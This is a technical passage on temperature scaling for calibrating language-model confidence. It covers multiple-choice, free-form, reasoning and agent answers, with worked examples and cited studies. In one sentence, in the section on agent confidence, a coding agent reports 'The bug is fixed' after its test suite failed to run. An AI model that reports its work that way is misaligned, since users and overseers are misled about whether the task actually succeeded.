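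Matching the averages gives 80% confidence and 80% accuracy overall, but it leaves the first group 5.9 points overconfident and the second 5.9 points underconfident, and its ECE is the highest of the three. The NLL fit removes most of the first group's overconfidence, because that loss penalizes confident errors heavily, but it makes the second group nine points underconfident. The three have nearly the same Brier score. No single temperature can calibrate both groups, so the choice depends on which errors matter most.

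Berta and colleagues give a theoretical reason to fit the temperature by NLL. They prove that, for a proper loss such as NLL, the calibration error equals the most that adjusting the probabilities could lower the loss. Fitting by NLL therefore removes as much of this error as a single temperature can, and the drop in NLL equals the amount removed. In the two-group example, the calibration error is 0.072 and the fitted temperature removes 0.062 of it. Fitting by ECE has no such guarantee because ECE isn't a proper loss.

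The choice has made little difference on real networks. Clarté and colleagues compared the NLL fit with matching the averages for eight combinations of image classifier and dataset. The two temperatures differed by at most 0.14. Matching the averages never gave a higher ECE and lowered it by at most half a percentage point, and the Brier scores were almost the same. They also found that matching the averages was consistently better in a simplified mathematical setting.

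NLL is a sensible default for fitting a single temperature, though methods that predict a temperature for every token sometimes use a modified loss. Matching the averages is an easy second check. If it gives a temperature far from the NLL one, as in the two-group example, the model's overconfidence probably varies too much between questions for one temperature to correct it well.

### Small calibration sets

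A small calibration set may contain no errors at all. The model that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of answering every question in a ten-question calibration set correctly. If it does, raising the confidence always lowers the loss, and the fit drives $T$ to zero. The model then assigns 100% confidence to every answer, although a fifth of its answers are wrong. Matching average confidence to accuracy fails in the same way, because the measured accuracy is 100%.

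Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never make a model more confident. In the search above, this means setting `high` to 1. This is reasonable for preference-tuned models, which are rarely underconfident, but it would also prevent correcting a model that is underconfident.

Smoothing is the other remedy. Berta and colleagues mix in a uniform distribution with a weight of $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of calibration examples. One can smooth the labels in the same way, treating each correct option as slightly less than certain. With ten two-option questions, the correct option counts as 21/22 and the other as 1/22. If the model gave the correct option 95% confidence on all ten questions, the fit would set the confidence to 95.5%.

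In this case, both remedies leave the model overconfident, at close to its original 95%, because ten correct answers contain no evidence that its confidence should be lower, and only more labelled questions can provide that evidence.

Even when a set contains errors, chance affects the fitted temperature. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points. At a measured 76% the fitted temperature would be 2.55, and at 84% it would be 1.78. With 1,000 questions, the corresponding range is 2.01 to 2.25. A few hundred labels are usually enough to show that a model is overconfident, but determining the temperature precisely takes more. With very few labels, a temperature predicted without labels can work better than a fitted one.

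### Working from log-probabilities

Many interfaces report log-probabilities instead of logits. As noted earlier, scaling these gives the same result, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position:

$$\log p_j = z_j - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Scaling multiplies that constant by $1/T$ for every option, so it cancels in the softmax. The sum can run over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't matter that the model gave some probability to tokens other than the option letters.

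Problems arise when an interface returns only the few most probable tokens. Suppose the four options have probabilities of 98%, 1.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%, and the interface omits the last two. Treating them as zero changes almost nothing at $T = 1$. At $T = 4$, it raises the top option's confidence from the correct 58% to 73%. Preference-tuned models tend to need high temperatures, which enlarge small probabilities.

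The problem is worse when the missing option is the correct one. Giving it zero probability makes the NLL infinite at every temperature, while dropping the question removes the kind of confident error that the fit should account for. It is better to substitute the lowest log-probability on the list, since the missing value can't be higher. At any given temperature, the true confidence then lies between the values computed with this substitute and with zero probability.

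If an interface applies the sampling temperature before reporting log-probabilities, the fitted temperature will be the correct value divided by the sampling temperature. With a sampling temperature of 0.7, a model that needs a temperature of 2.1 would appear to need 3.

Access to log-probabilities varies by provider and model. For their 2026 paper, Kumaran and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o from OpenAI's interface, and for DeepSeek and Qwen models from the hosting company Together.ai. They had to sample from DeepSeek at a temperature of 0.7, because the interface gave no log-probabilities when the model always chose the top token. They ran Google's open model Gemma 3 27B themselves, which gave them access to every logit.

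An earlier paper, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), left OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview out of its confidence analysis because the interface didn't expose the logits. Neither paper measured the confidence of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Providers can change what they return with each release, so it is best to check the documentation for the exact model before collecting labels.

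### From forecasts to language models

Cox's 1958 method for yes-or-no forecasts estimated $b$ from the outcomes and tested whether it differed from 1. A value between 0 and 1 meant that the forecasts varied too much, which is now called overconfidence, and a value above 1 meant that they varied too little. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

When Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* in 2017, they knew of no earlier use of a temperature for calibration. They fitted the temperature by minimising NLL on held-out data and compared it with more flexible corrections. For a 110-layer network trained to sort images into 100 classes, a single temperature reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters, raised the ECE to 25.5%. Giving each class its own multiplier worked about as well as one temperature,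 and the fitted multipliers were nearly identical, so the error in these networks was close to a uniform stretching of the logits.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, extended temperature scaling to language models that answer questions. Their main model was UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 trained on many question-answering datasets. They used the log-probability of each complete candidate answer as its logit. The candidates formed a short, fixed list, so the researchers could scale the probabilities of whole answers without the complications of free text.

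On a difficult set of multiple-choice questions, the fitted temperature lowered the ECE from 0.144 to 0.075, while accuracy stayed at 43.1%. It helped much less when the candidates were phrases the system had picked out of a passage, lowering the ECE only from 0.114 to 0.107. The researchers suggest that automatically generated candidates are harder to calibrate than options written by people. These models had no preference training, so the results show that the method works for language models in general, but they don't show how well it corrects the miscalibration caused by preference tuning.

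### Temperatures for recent models

More recent measurements cover instruction-tuned models. In their 2025 paper, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, one correct and one off by 50%. They tuned the temperature on 40,000 questions and got 3.3. The 2026 paper calibrated on 1,000 questions from a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Both papers minimised ECE, although they cite Guo and colleagues, who minimised NLL.

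| Model | Task | Accuracy | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Latitude, two options | 75.6% | 3.3 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Latitude, two options | 82.0% | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Latitude, closer options | 77.9% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Divisibility by 8, two options | 74.2% | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA, four options | 63.7% | 4.1 | 0.046 |
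| Gemma 3 27B | SimpleQA, four options | 55.1% | 5.1 | 0.049 |
| Qwen 80B | SimpleQA, four options | 65.8% | 4.9 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek 671B | SimpleQA, four options | 67.7% | 29.3 | 0.0065 |

All eight temperatures are well above 1, so every model was overconfident on these tasks. But the values vary widely even for the same model, and Gemma 3 27B's fitted temperature was 2.5 for latitudes and 5.1 for SimpleQA. The tasks differ in difficulty, number of options and prompt, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

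After scaling, GPT-4o's confidence on the latitude questions was still off by an average of 14 percentage points. The researchers chose the temperature by minimising ECE directly, so no other temperature would have given a lower figure on the same data, provided their search found the true minimum.

The fitted temperature of 29.3 for DeepSeek 671B is an outlier. It reduces the odds implied by a logit gap of 20 from almost 500 million to one to about two to one. The length of the model's responses may explain part of this. The other three models produced at most three tokens, while DeepSeek wrote at length despite instructions to give only a number, and the researchers allowed it up to 5,000 tokens. The text it wrote before the answer may have left almost no doubt about which number would come next.

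## Scaling free-form answers and answers reached by reasoning

On a multiple-choice question, the obvious probability to scale is the one the model gives to the letter it chose. A free-form answer has no obvious equivalent, because it spans many tokens, could be phrased in many ways, and isn't chosen from a fixed list. Before fitting a temperature, one has to decide which number to use as the model's confidence.

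### Five measures of confidence

The table lists five candidates for an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$.

| Measure | Formula | Cost beyond writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-sequence probability | $p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | None, if the interface returns log-probabilities |
| Length-normalised probability | $p(y \mid x)^{1/n}$ | None, on the same condition |
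| Yes/no question about the answer | $p(\text{yes}) / (p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no}))$ | One short call that returns log-probabilities |
| Semantic confidence | $k/m$, where $k$ of $m$ sampled answers share a meaning | $m$ sampled answers and a model to compare them |
| Stated percentage | $s$, as the model writes it | A few more tokens |

The whole-sequence probability is the chance that the model would write exactly this text. It shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 95%, a two-token answer gets 90% and a ten-token answer gets 60%. It also understates the model's confidence in an answer that can be phrased in several ways. A model that gives 40% to "Shylock" and 35% to "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" is 75% sure of the name.

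Taking the $n$-th root of an $n$-token answer's probability gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which removes the penalty for length. However, it can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer are certain and the tenth, a name, has a probability of 40%, the whole-sequence probability is 40% but the length-normalised one is 91%. Length normalisation is equivalent to applying a temperature of $n$ to the whole answer without renormalising over other answers.

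The model can be shown the question with its own written answer and asked, yes or no, whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues used this method and called the result P(True). Because there are now only two options, a temperature for their logits can be fitted exactly as for multiple choice, with "yes" as the correct option whenever the answer was right. Overconfidence is a particular concern here, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported that instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident about their own answers. Thermometer, which a later section describes, is a method for tasks without labels and also covers free-form answers.

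Semantic confidence is the share of probability, or of samples, that falls on answers with the same meaning. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) compute it by first sampling several answers to the same question. They then use a second model to check which answers imply each other, and cluster those that do. Each cluster's confidence is its score divided by the total score of all clusters.

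The choice of score matters. Suppose a model gives ten answers when asked whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is. Six name Shylock, three Antonio and one Jessica, with length-normalised probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. Four of the seven scores that Lamb and colleagues compare give these results.

| Score for a cluster | Shylock | Antonio | Jessica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 60% | 30% | 10% |
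| Sum of length-normalised probabilities | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Mean of length-normalised probabilities | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Product of those probabilities, times the share of samples | 67% | 16% | 17% |

Before temperature scaling, confidence in the same answer ranges from 47% to 72%, depending on the score used to measure it. A temperature fitted for one score therefore can't be reused for another.

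### Rescaling a stated percentage

Many interfaces return only text, which leaves the percentage the model writes down. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, treat a stated confidence $s$ as a distribution over two outcomes, with $s$ for right and $1-s$ for wrong. Using the logarithms of these two numbers as logits gives

$$s_T = \frac{s^{1/T}}{s^{1/T} + (1-s)^{1/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)}.$$

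The formula divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, by $T$. At $T = 2$, a stated confidence of 90% (odds of nine to one) becomes 75% (odds of three to one). The same formula works for any other estimate of the probability that an answer is right.

A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, which no finite temperature can change, so it must first be replaced with a slightly lower number. The choice of replacement strongly affects the fit. Luo and colleagues applied the formula to a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, using MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The fitted temperature was about 47.9 and the highest rescaled confidence was 62%, which implies that the software replaced 100% with a number about one ten-billionth below it. At that temperature a stated 99% becomes 52%, so going from a stated 99% to 100% raises the rescaled confidence about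 four times as much as going from 50% to 99%. With 99.9% as the replacement, a temperature of about 14 would have given the same 62%. Luo and colleagues take the high temperature as a sign of severe overconfidence. The model was overconfident, but the temperature was so high mostly because the replacement was so close to 100%.

A temperature also can't move a confidence across 50%, including for the yes/no question. The same Qwen model answered only about 11% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly while stating almost complete confidence, with an ECE of 0.89. Even an infinite temperature would leave its confidence at 50%, about 39 points too high. Platt scaling avoids this limit by adding an offset. The corrected confidence is $1/(1+e^{-(au+b)})$ for a score $u$ and two fitted numbers $a$ and $b$. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*,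 applied it to the written answers that Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. He derived one log-probability score from each answer and fitted $a = 1.44$ and $b = -0.46$ on 500 calibration questions.

Stated percentages also partly reflect a model's readiness to stand by its answer. In Kumaran's experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. He measured how well confidence predicted correctness by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. He measured how well it predicted abstention in the same way, comparing answers the model kept with answers it withheld. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the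 AUROC of stated confidence was 0.16 higher for abstention than for correctness. Temperature-scaled option probabilities had no such gap. Rescaling can bring the average stated percentage into line with accuracy, but it won't stop the ratings from partly reflecting this readiness.

Some confidence ratings contain almost no information to rescale. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on difficult multiple-choice questions, it answered 100 more than 98% of the time. Asking it to choose from ten verbal labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", gave a more useful spread of ratings. He counted the top label as 95%, which avoids the infinite log-odds of a 100% rating.

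### Choosing a measure and labelling the answers

Rescaling a finished confidence score doesn't change how the answers rank, so how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the measure itself. Luo and colleagues compared three measures on one Qwen2.5-7B model, using questions similar to its training data. Of the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, 45.5% were right when the model stated its confidence, 56% when confidence was length-normalised probability, and 78.5% when it was the share of eight responses that agreed with the model's main answer. Measuring agreement requires eight responses per question, but no temperature could have produced the same improvement from the other two measures. The model was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, so the gap may be different after preference tuning.

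Free-form answers are also harder to label. An exact text match rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, so researchers often have another language model judge correctness. Luo and colleagues had three models judge the same answers. For the model above, the error rate averaged over all confidence cut-offs was 0.51, 0.59 or 0.61 depending on the judge. A lenient judge makes the model look more accurate, which lowers the fitted temperature and leaves confidence too high, so it helps to have people check a sample of the labels before fitting.

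### Scaling tokens and scaling answers

For measures based on token probabilities, there are two ways to apply a temperature. One is to scale the distribution over whole answers,

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}.$$

The sum runs over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of ten tokens, it has $10^{50}$ terms. Language model software therefore scales each token's distribution separately and multiplies the resulting probabilities. This takes little compute, but it normalises at every step without accounting for how many answers each token leads to.

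Scaling whole answers and scaling each token can move confidence in opposite directions. Suppose a model starts its answer with one of two words, at 60% and 40%. The first word leads to three equally likely answers, at 20% each, and the second leads to a single answer, at 40%. At $T = 2$, scaling whole answers lowers the single answer's probability to 32%. Scaling each token changes the probabilities of the opening words to 55% and 45%, which raises the single answer's probability to 45%, even if the temperature was raised to correct overconfidence.

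Mattei and Loureiro give a similar example for entropy. Their model generates two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first was 1, and with probability 0.01 if the first was 0. The table gives the entropy of the complete answer in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and the probability of "00", the most likely answer at $T = 1$.

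| Temperature | Inverse temperature | Entropy, tokens scaled | Entropy, answers scaled | "00", tokens scaled | "00", answers scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 40.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 48.0% | 64.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 45.0% | 39.2% |

Entropy rises steadily with temperature when whole answers are scaled. When individual tokens are scaled, however, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers entropy from 1.08 to 1.05. At 0.1, the first token is more often 1, which is followed by an uncertain second token. At 0.5, more answers start with a different token and continue predictably, and this lowers entropy by more than the added randomness at each step raises it.

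Token scaling can change which complete answer ranks first. As the temperature approaches zero, the model writes the likelier token at each step and ends up with "11", an answer whose original probability was only 26%. In this example, "11" overtakes "00" once the temperature falls below about 0.08. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the top choice only for each token separately, so a system that ranks complete answers by their token-scaled probabilities needs its accuracy checked again. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real language models behave like their example.

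In 2023, Shih and colleagues called token-by-token scaling "myopic" and proposed long-horizon temperature scaling, a workable approximation to scaling whole sequences. According to Mattei and Loureiro, it gives a much better trade-off between the quality and variety of generated text. That is an advantage for sampling and doesn't establish that the resulting confidences are calibrated. A simpler option for calibration is to scale whole answers over a short list of candidates, as Jiang and colleagues did with UnifiedQA. Its main weakness is that the list may not include the correct answer.

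### Sampling at a high temperature

A system can correct its reported confidence without generating text at the fitted temperature. Generating text at temperatures like those fitted to option letters, which are often between 2 and 5, would ruin it.

The size of the vocabulary explains why. Suppose a model gives the right next token a probability of 99.9% and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 100,000 others. The right token's probability falls to 68% at $T = 1.5$, 9% at $T = 2$ and less than 0.5% at $T = 3$. If only three alternatives shared the 0.1%, as in a four-option question, the top option would still have 83% at $T = 3$. Real models spread the remainder less evenly, but a long list of unlikely tokens still gains a lot of probability at high temperatures.

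In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to draw random numbers from specified distributions at sampling temperatures from 0.5 to 5, and counted how many outputs were valid numbers. For most models, the share of valid outputs held steady up to 1.5 and then fell sharply. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave valid output 99% of the time at $T = 1$, 78% at 1.5, 18% at 2 and 0.1% at 3. No model stayed above 30% at $T = 3$, and almost no outputs were valid at $T = 5$.

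Higher temperatures sometimes brought the valid numbers closer to the requested distribution, but only moderately. Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight, 10 of the 12 models did worse than they did with fine-tuning for the task. The exact limits may not carry over from drawing random numbers to answering questions. But each number is only a few tokens long, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to pick a token that derails it.

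Semantic confidence is an exception to the rule about separating the two temperatures, because it is calculated from the samples. If all ten samples agree, the confidence is 100% and later scaling cannot lower it. Finding any alternatives then requires sampling at a higher temperature, although the user can still receive an answer generated at a lower one. If the samples disagree, one can scale each answer's share directly. At $T = 2$, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become 47%, 33% and 19%.

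Lamb and colleagues take the first route, fitting one temperature to the tokens of reference answers and then sampling at that temperature. In tests on short factual questions with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this gave better calibrated semantic confidence than the fixed temperatures common in earlier work. It also outperformed token-adaptive temperatures (discussed in a later section). The method separated right answers from wrong ones better too, which rescaling a finished score can't do, because new samples can change how confident the model is on one question relative to another.

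### Answers that follow a long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final answer is then often close to 1, because the reasoning has usually already reached an answer and the last token only repeats it. That token's probability doesn't include the uncertainty from earlier steps, such as choosing a method or accepting a doubtful step. This may be why DeepSeek 671B needed such an extreme temperature in the multiple-choice results above.

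Kumaran tried to measure confidence before this happens. He used the following procedure with Gemini 3 Flash and the reasoning mode of Qwen 3 235B on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a difficult ten-option test.

1. Let the model finish its reasoning and record its final answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and send it back to the model.
3. Ask for the current answer in a fixed format and record the log-probabilities of the options.
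4. Fit one temperature on separate calibration questions by minimising ECE.
5. Report the scaled probability of the answer the model finally gave.

The procedure does not change the final answer, but it requires one extra call in which the model processes nearly the whole trace again. It also requires access to the trace and the log-probabilities, and Kumaran had both for only two of his four reasoning models.

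The best point in the reasoning trace to read the answer probabilities depends on the task. On SuperGPQA, a hard set of expert questions, Gemini often hadn't chosen an option 95% of the way through the trace, and the AUROC for correctness was about 0.52, barely above chance. Kumaran therefore read the probabilities after the complete trace, where the AUROC was 0.58. They were far more saturated there, at 71% on his measure compared with 9% at the earlier point. The 95% point is best treated as a setting to test on calibration questions, because reading too early can miss the model's final answer and reading too late can miss its uncertainty.

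Even with this procedure, the results were weak. In models that answered without reasoning, the scaled option probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, but its AUROC was only between 0.62 and 0.80. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran's results for reasoning models measure only how well answers were ranked, so they don't show how much calibration error remained after scaling. They do suggest that a probability taken at one point in the trace captures little of the model's uncertainty, and temperature scaling can't recover the rest.

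Sampling several complete traces and counting how often they reach the same answer would include uncertainty from the reasoning itself, but it repeats the most compute-intensive part of the process. The share of traces that agree also isn't automatically calibrated, so it would still need a correction fitted to labelled questions. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence from Nakkiran and colleagues that chain-of-thought reasoning harms calibration on question answering.

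### Confidence in an agent's work

An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to their results. The user wants to know whether the whole task succeeded, and the probability of the agent's last message is a poor guide to that. For example, a coding agent can write "The bug is fixed" with a probability near 1 after a test suite failed to run. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes further obstacles: many agents run on models whose token probabilities are hidden, and repeating a run to check for agreement can be expensive.

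King and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on software engineering, office workflows and tasks that draw on a library of skills. One baseline uses a second model to compute the length-normalised probability of the agent's final action. It appeared well calibrated but separated successful from failed runs hardly better than chance. The agents succeeded in 73.3% of 900 coding runs, and a score that stayed near that rate for every run would have the same weakness as the flat 70% forecast described earlier. Another baseline adapts the yes/no question by sampling ten true-or-false verdicts on the run, each reached by reasoning, and taking the share that are "true". Because of the cost, they tried it with only one of their two judging models.

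Their own method breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". A language model attaches evidence from the run to each claim and outputs a confidence, and the product of these confidences is the confidence that the whole task succeeded. The method had the lowest calibration error and Brier score on all three benchmarks, and its best version cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate. Multiplying the confidences is valid only if the claims are independent given the run. If one mistake tends to make several claims false together, the product will be too low.

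King and colleagues avoided any fitted correction, including temperature scaling, because labelled runs are expensive and go out of date when the agent or its tools change. A developer who has labelled runs could apply the log-odds formula to the final score. Applying it to each smaller claim instead would give a very different result, for much the same reason that scaling tokens differs from scaling answers. For example, ten claims at 95% each multiply to a final score of 60%. At $T = 2$, scaling the final score gives 55%, while scaling each claim first lowers each one to 81% and their product to 13%.

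## Errors that remain after a single temperature is fitted

A temperature can pass every overall check on new questions from the same task and still give the wrong confidence on all of them. Suppose half of a test's two-option questions are about history and half about law, and a model answers all of them with 95% confidence. It gets 95% of the history questions right but only 60% of the law questions, so its overall accuracy is 77.5%. A fitted temperature of about 2.38 lowers every confidence to 77.5%, which is correct overall but too low for history and too high for law.

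| | $T = 1$ | $T = 2.38$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on every question | 95% | 77.5% |
| ECE, all questions | 0.175 | 0 |
| ECE, history (95% right) | 0 | 0.175 |
| ECE, law (60% right) | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| NLL, all questions | 0.714 | 0.533 |
| NLL, history | 0.199 | 0.317 |
| NLL, law | 1.229 | 0.750 |

The overall ECE falls to zero because all the answers share one bin, where underconfidence on history cancels overconfidence on law. The average of the two groups' ECEs is 0.175 at both temperatures, so by that measure the fit only moved error from law to history. The overall NLL does improve, because confident errors on law questions had added so much to it. Separate temperatures of 1 for history and 7.26 for law would calibrate both groups and lower the overall NLL further, to 0.436.

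No other adjustment of the probabilities could separate the two groups, because the model gives them identical probabilities. A correction has to use other information, such as the subject of the question.

### Why the remaining errors point in opposite directions

Raising the temperature lowers average confidence, so an overconfident group needs a higher temperature and an underconfident group needs a lower one. If a model has both kinds of group, any change that improves one group's average confidence worsens the other's.

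Fitting a single temperature tends to create this situation even where it didn't exist before. The slope of the overall NLL is the average of the groups' slopes, weighted by their shares $w_g$ of the questions, and it is zero at the fitted inverse temperature $b$:

$$\sum_g w_g\, \ell_g'(b) = 0.$$

As shown earlier, multiplying a group's slope by $b$ gives its observed NLL minus its expected NLL, which is positive if the group is overconfident. If one group's slope is positive at the fitted temperature, at least one other group's must be negative. In the example, the observed NLL is about 0.22 above the expected value for law and 0.22 below it for history. The single temperature always lies between the lowest and highest temperatures that separate fits would give, so correcting the other groups usually miscalibrates a group that was already calibrated.

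In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) measured this effect on 307,900 test questions. They fine-tuned small Qwen3.5 models on 13 million labelled decisions in Chinese to make typed-decision models, which read a text and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option without writing an answer. They then fitted each model's temperature on about 2,000 held-out decisions. The table gives the ECE of two of these models before and after scaling. The larger one was also trained to mark names and other items in a text.

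| Questions | 0.8B model, $T = 1$ | 0.8B model, $T = 1.108$ | 4B model, $T = 1$ | 4B model, $T = 1.099$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.07% | 0.28% | 0.97% | 0.14% |
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% | 2.84% | 1.56% |
| Medical | 0.17% | 1.13% | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Legal | 5.70% | 4.03% | 2.45% | 1.69% |
| Financial | 1.50% | 3.06% | 1.51% | 1.44% |

Before scaling, the 0.8B model was 3.0 points overconfident on general questions, while its average confidence on medical questions matched its accuracy. Scaling reduced the error on general questions to 1.4 points but left medical answers 1.1 points underconfident and financial answers 2.0 points underconfident. The overall ECE of 0.28% is lower than the ECE of any single domain because errors of opposite sign cancel within the bins. For one of the 2B models, though, scaling improved calibration in all four domains. The errors are small, as expected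 after so much training on labelled decisions. Preference-tuned models often start with calibration errors of 10 to 40 points, so differences between groups could be much larger.

### Checking groups of questions

Yan and Guo recommend reporting ECE for each domain alongside the overall figure. On most tests, calibration is worth checking by subject, question type and the option the model chose. Grouping by chosen option can reveal a model that leans towards one answer, since it will tend to be overconfident when it picks that answer and underconfident when it picks another.

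The simplest statistic for each group is average confidence minus accuracy, which, unlike ECE, shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this measure, borrowed from psychology, to models' verbalized confidence. Models tended to be overconfident on datasets testing logical reasoning and hallucination detection, and underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN, where they performed very well. Easy and hard questions are therefore worth checking separately for opposite errors.

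After scaling, ECE can be low overall but much higher within small groups of requests. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited a typed-decision model called Laya on requests in Portuguese, each with five possible intents. A temperature of 1.77, fitted on 1,000 requests, lowered the ECE on another 1,000 from 0.110 to 0.045. But among scenarios with at least 30 requests, the median ECE after scaling was 0.142, and requests about dates and times had an ECE of 0.312.

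Brom points out that part of that difference is noise, because ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 30 answers, six each at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence. With one bin per level, its measured ECE would average 0.14. The median figure could be largely noise if most scenarios were small, but 0.312 is harder to explain this way.

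Average confidence minus accuracy is not biased upward, but it is still uncertain. At about 70% accuracy, its standard error is roughly eight percentage points with 30 questions and five with 100. A gap of less than twice the standard error is weak evidence of a problem, and about one in 20 well-calibrated groups will exceed that limit by chance. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a group, so it is worth plotting a separate reliability diagram for each large group.

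### When the top answer is wrong

Changing the temperature can't move the right answer ahead of a wrong one. With two options, it also can't bring confidence in the chosen answer below 50%, so a group of yes/no answers that are right less than half the time remains overconfident at every temperature.

This limit matters in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026), which asked 12 instruction-tuned models whether one variable directly causes another and compared their yes/no answers with six published causal graphs. In one illustration, exposure to a virus causes infection and infection causes a positive test. Exposure affects the test only indirectly, so the right answer to "Does exposure directly cause a positive test?" is no.

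The models answered "yes" far too often, wrongly reporting a direct link for 40.0% of indirect relations, 36.0% of reversed ones and 28.2% of other unlinked pairs. On the largest graph, which has 186 variables, an average of only 1.8% of the larger models' "yes" answers matched a link. Even an infinite temperature would leave confidence in these answers about 48 percentage points too high. Direct links are so rare on this graph that almost every "no" is correct, so a higher temperature would make those answers underconfident. Checking calibration separately for "yes" and "no" answers would reveal both errors. The published graphs may omit some real links, but those omissions are unlikely to account for so many false "yes" answers.

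Kumar and colleagues rescaled the saved yes/no logits of two models. Higher temperatures reduced the calibration error and Brier score of Gemma 4 31B, while those of Qwen2.5-72B changed less. The AUROC for correctness barely changed for either model.

Correcting the answers themselves requires changing the question or bringing in other evidence. The researchers asked four models to choose between a link in one direction, a link in the other and no direct link. Only Gemma improved on both accuracy measures, and only slightly. They also repeated each question with five different prompts. Keeping only the links that appeared in the answers to at least four prompts raised the larger models' precision, the share of reported links that were real, from 25.0% to 33.1%. This discards doubtful answers instead of correcting them, and it loses some real links.

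### Separate temperatures for groups

If groups are known in advance, each can have its own temperature. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) uses a two-level version of this method for typed-decision models trained on 15 collections of questions. Each question is answered with yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale.

1. Fit one temperature for the model, $T_{\text{model}}$, on calibration questions from all the collections.
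2. Divide the logits by $T_{\text{model}}$.
3. For each question type $\tau$ with at least ten calibration questions, fit a relative temperature $T_\tau$ between 0.5 and 5.
4. Compute the probabilities for a question of type $\tau$ as $\text{softmax}\big(\mathbf{z}/(T_{\text{model}}T_\tau)\big)$.

This adds four numbers to each model. Unless $T_\tau$ reaches one of its bounds, the product $T_{\text{model}}T_\tau$ equals the temperature from a separate fit to that type. The first level is a fallback for types with too few labels, and the bounds keep a small sample from producing an extreme value.

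Rastogi states that the shared temperature can't correct both errors if a model is overconfident on one collection of yes/no questions and underconfident on another. This is the same problem as with history and law, but within a single question type. The reported ECE values were measured after both steps, so they don't show how much the type temperatures contributed.

Two other studies suggest that fitting temperatures to finer groups doesn't always help. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026) compares four schemes for a Turkish typed-decision model: no temperature, a single one, one for each question type, and one for each combination of type and number of options. It picks the scheme with the lowest NLL on separate questions, preferring a simpler one if the difference is within 0.001. This rule selected a single temperature of 1.26.

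*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examines stated confidence in 14 combinations of model and task. Fitting one temperature for all 14 gave an average ECE of 0.157, and fitting one for each combination reduced it to 0.072. Fitting one for each task, shared across models, barely improved on a single temperature, with an average ECE of 0.155.

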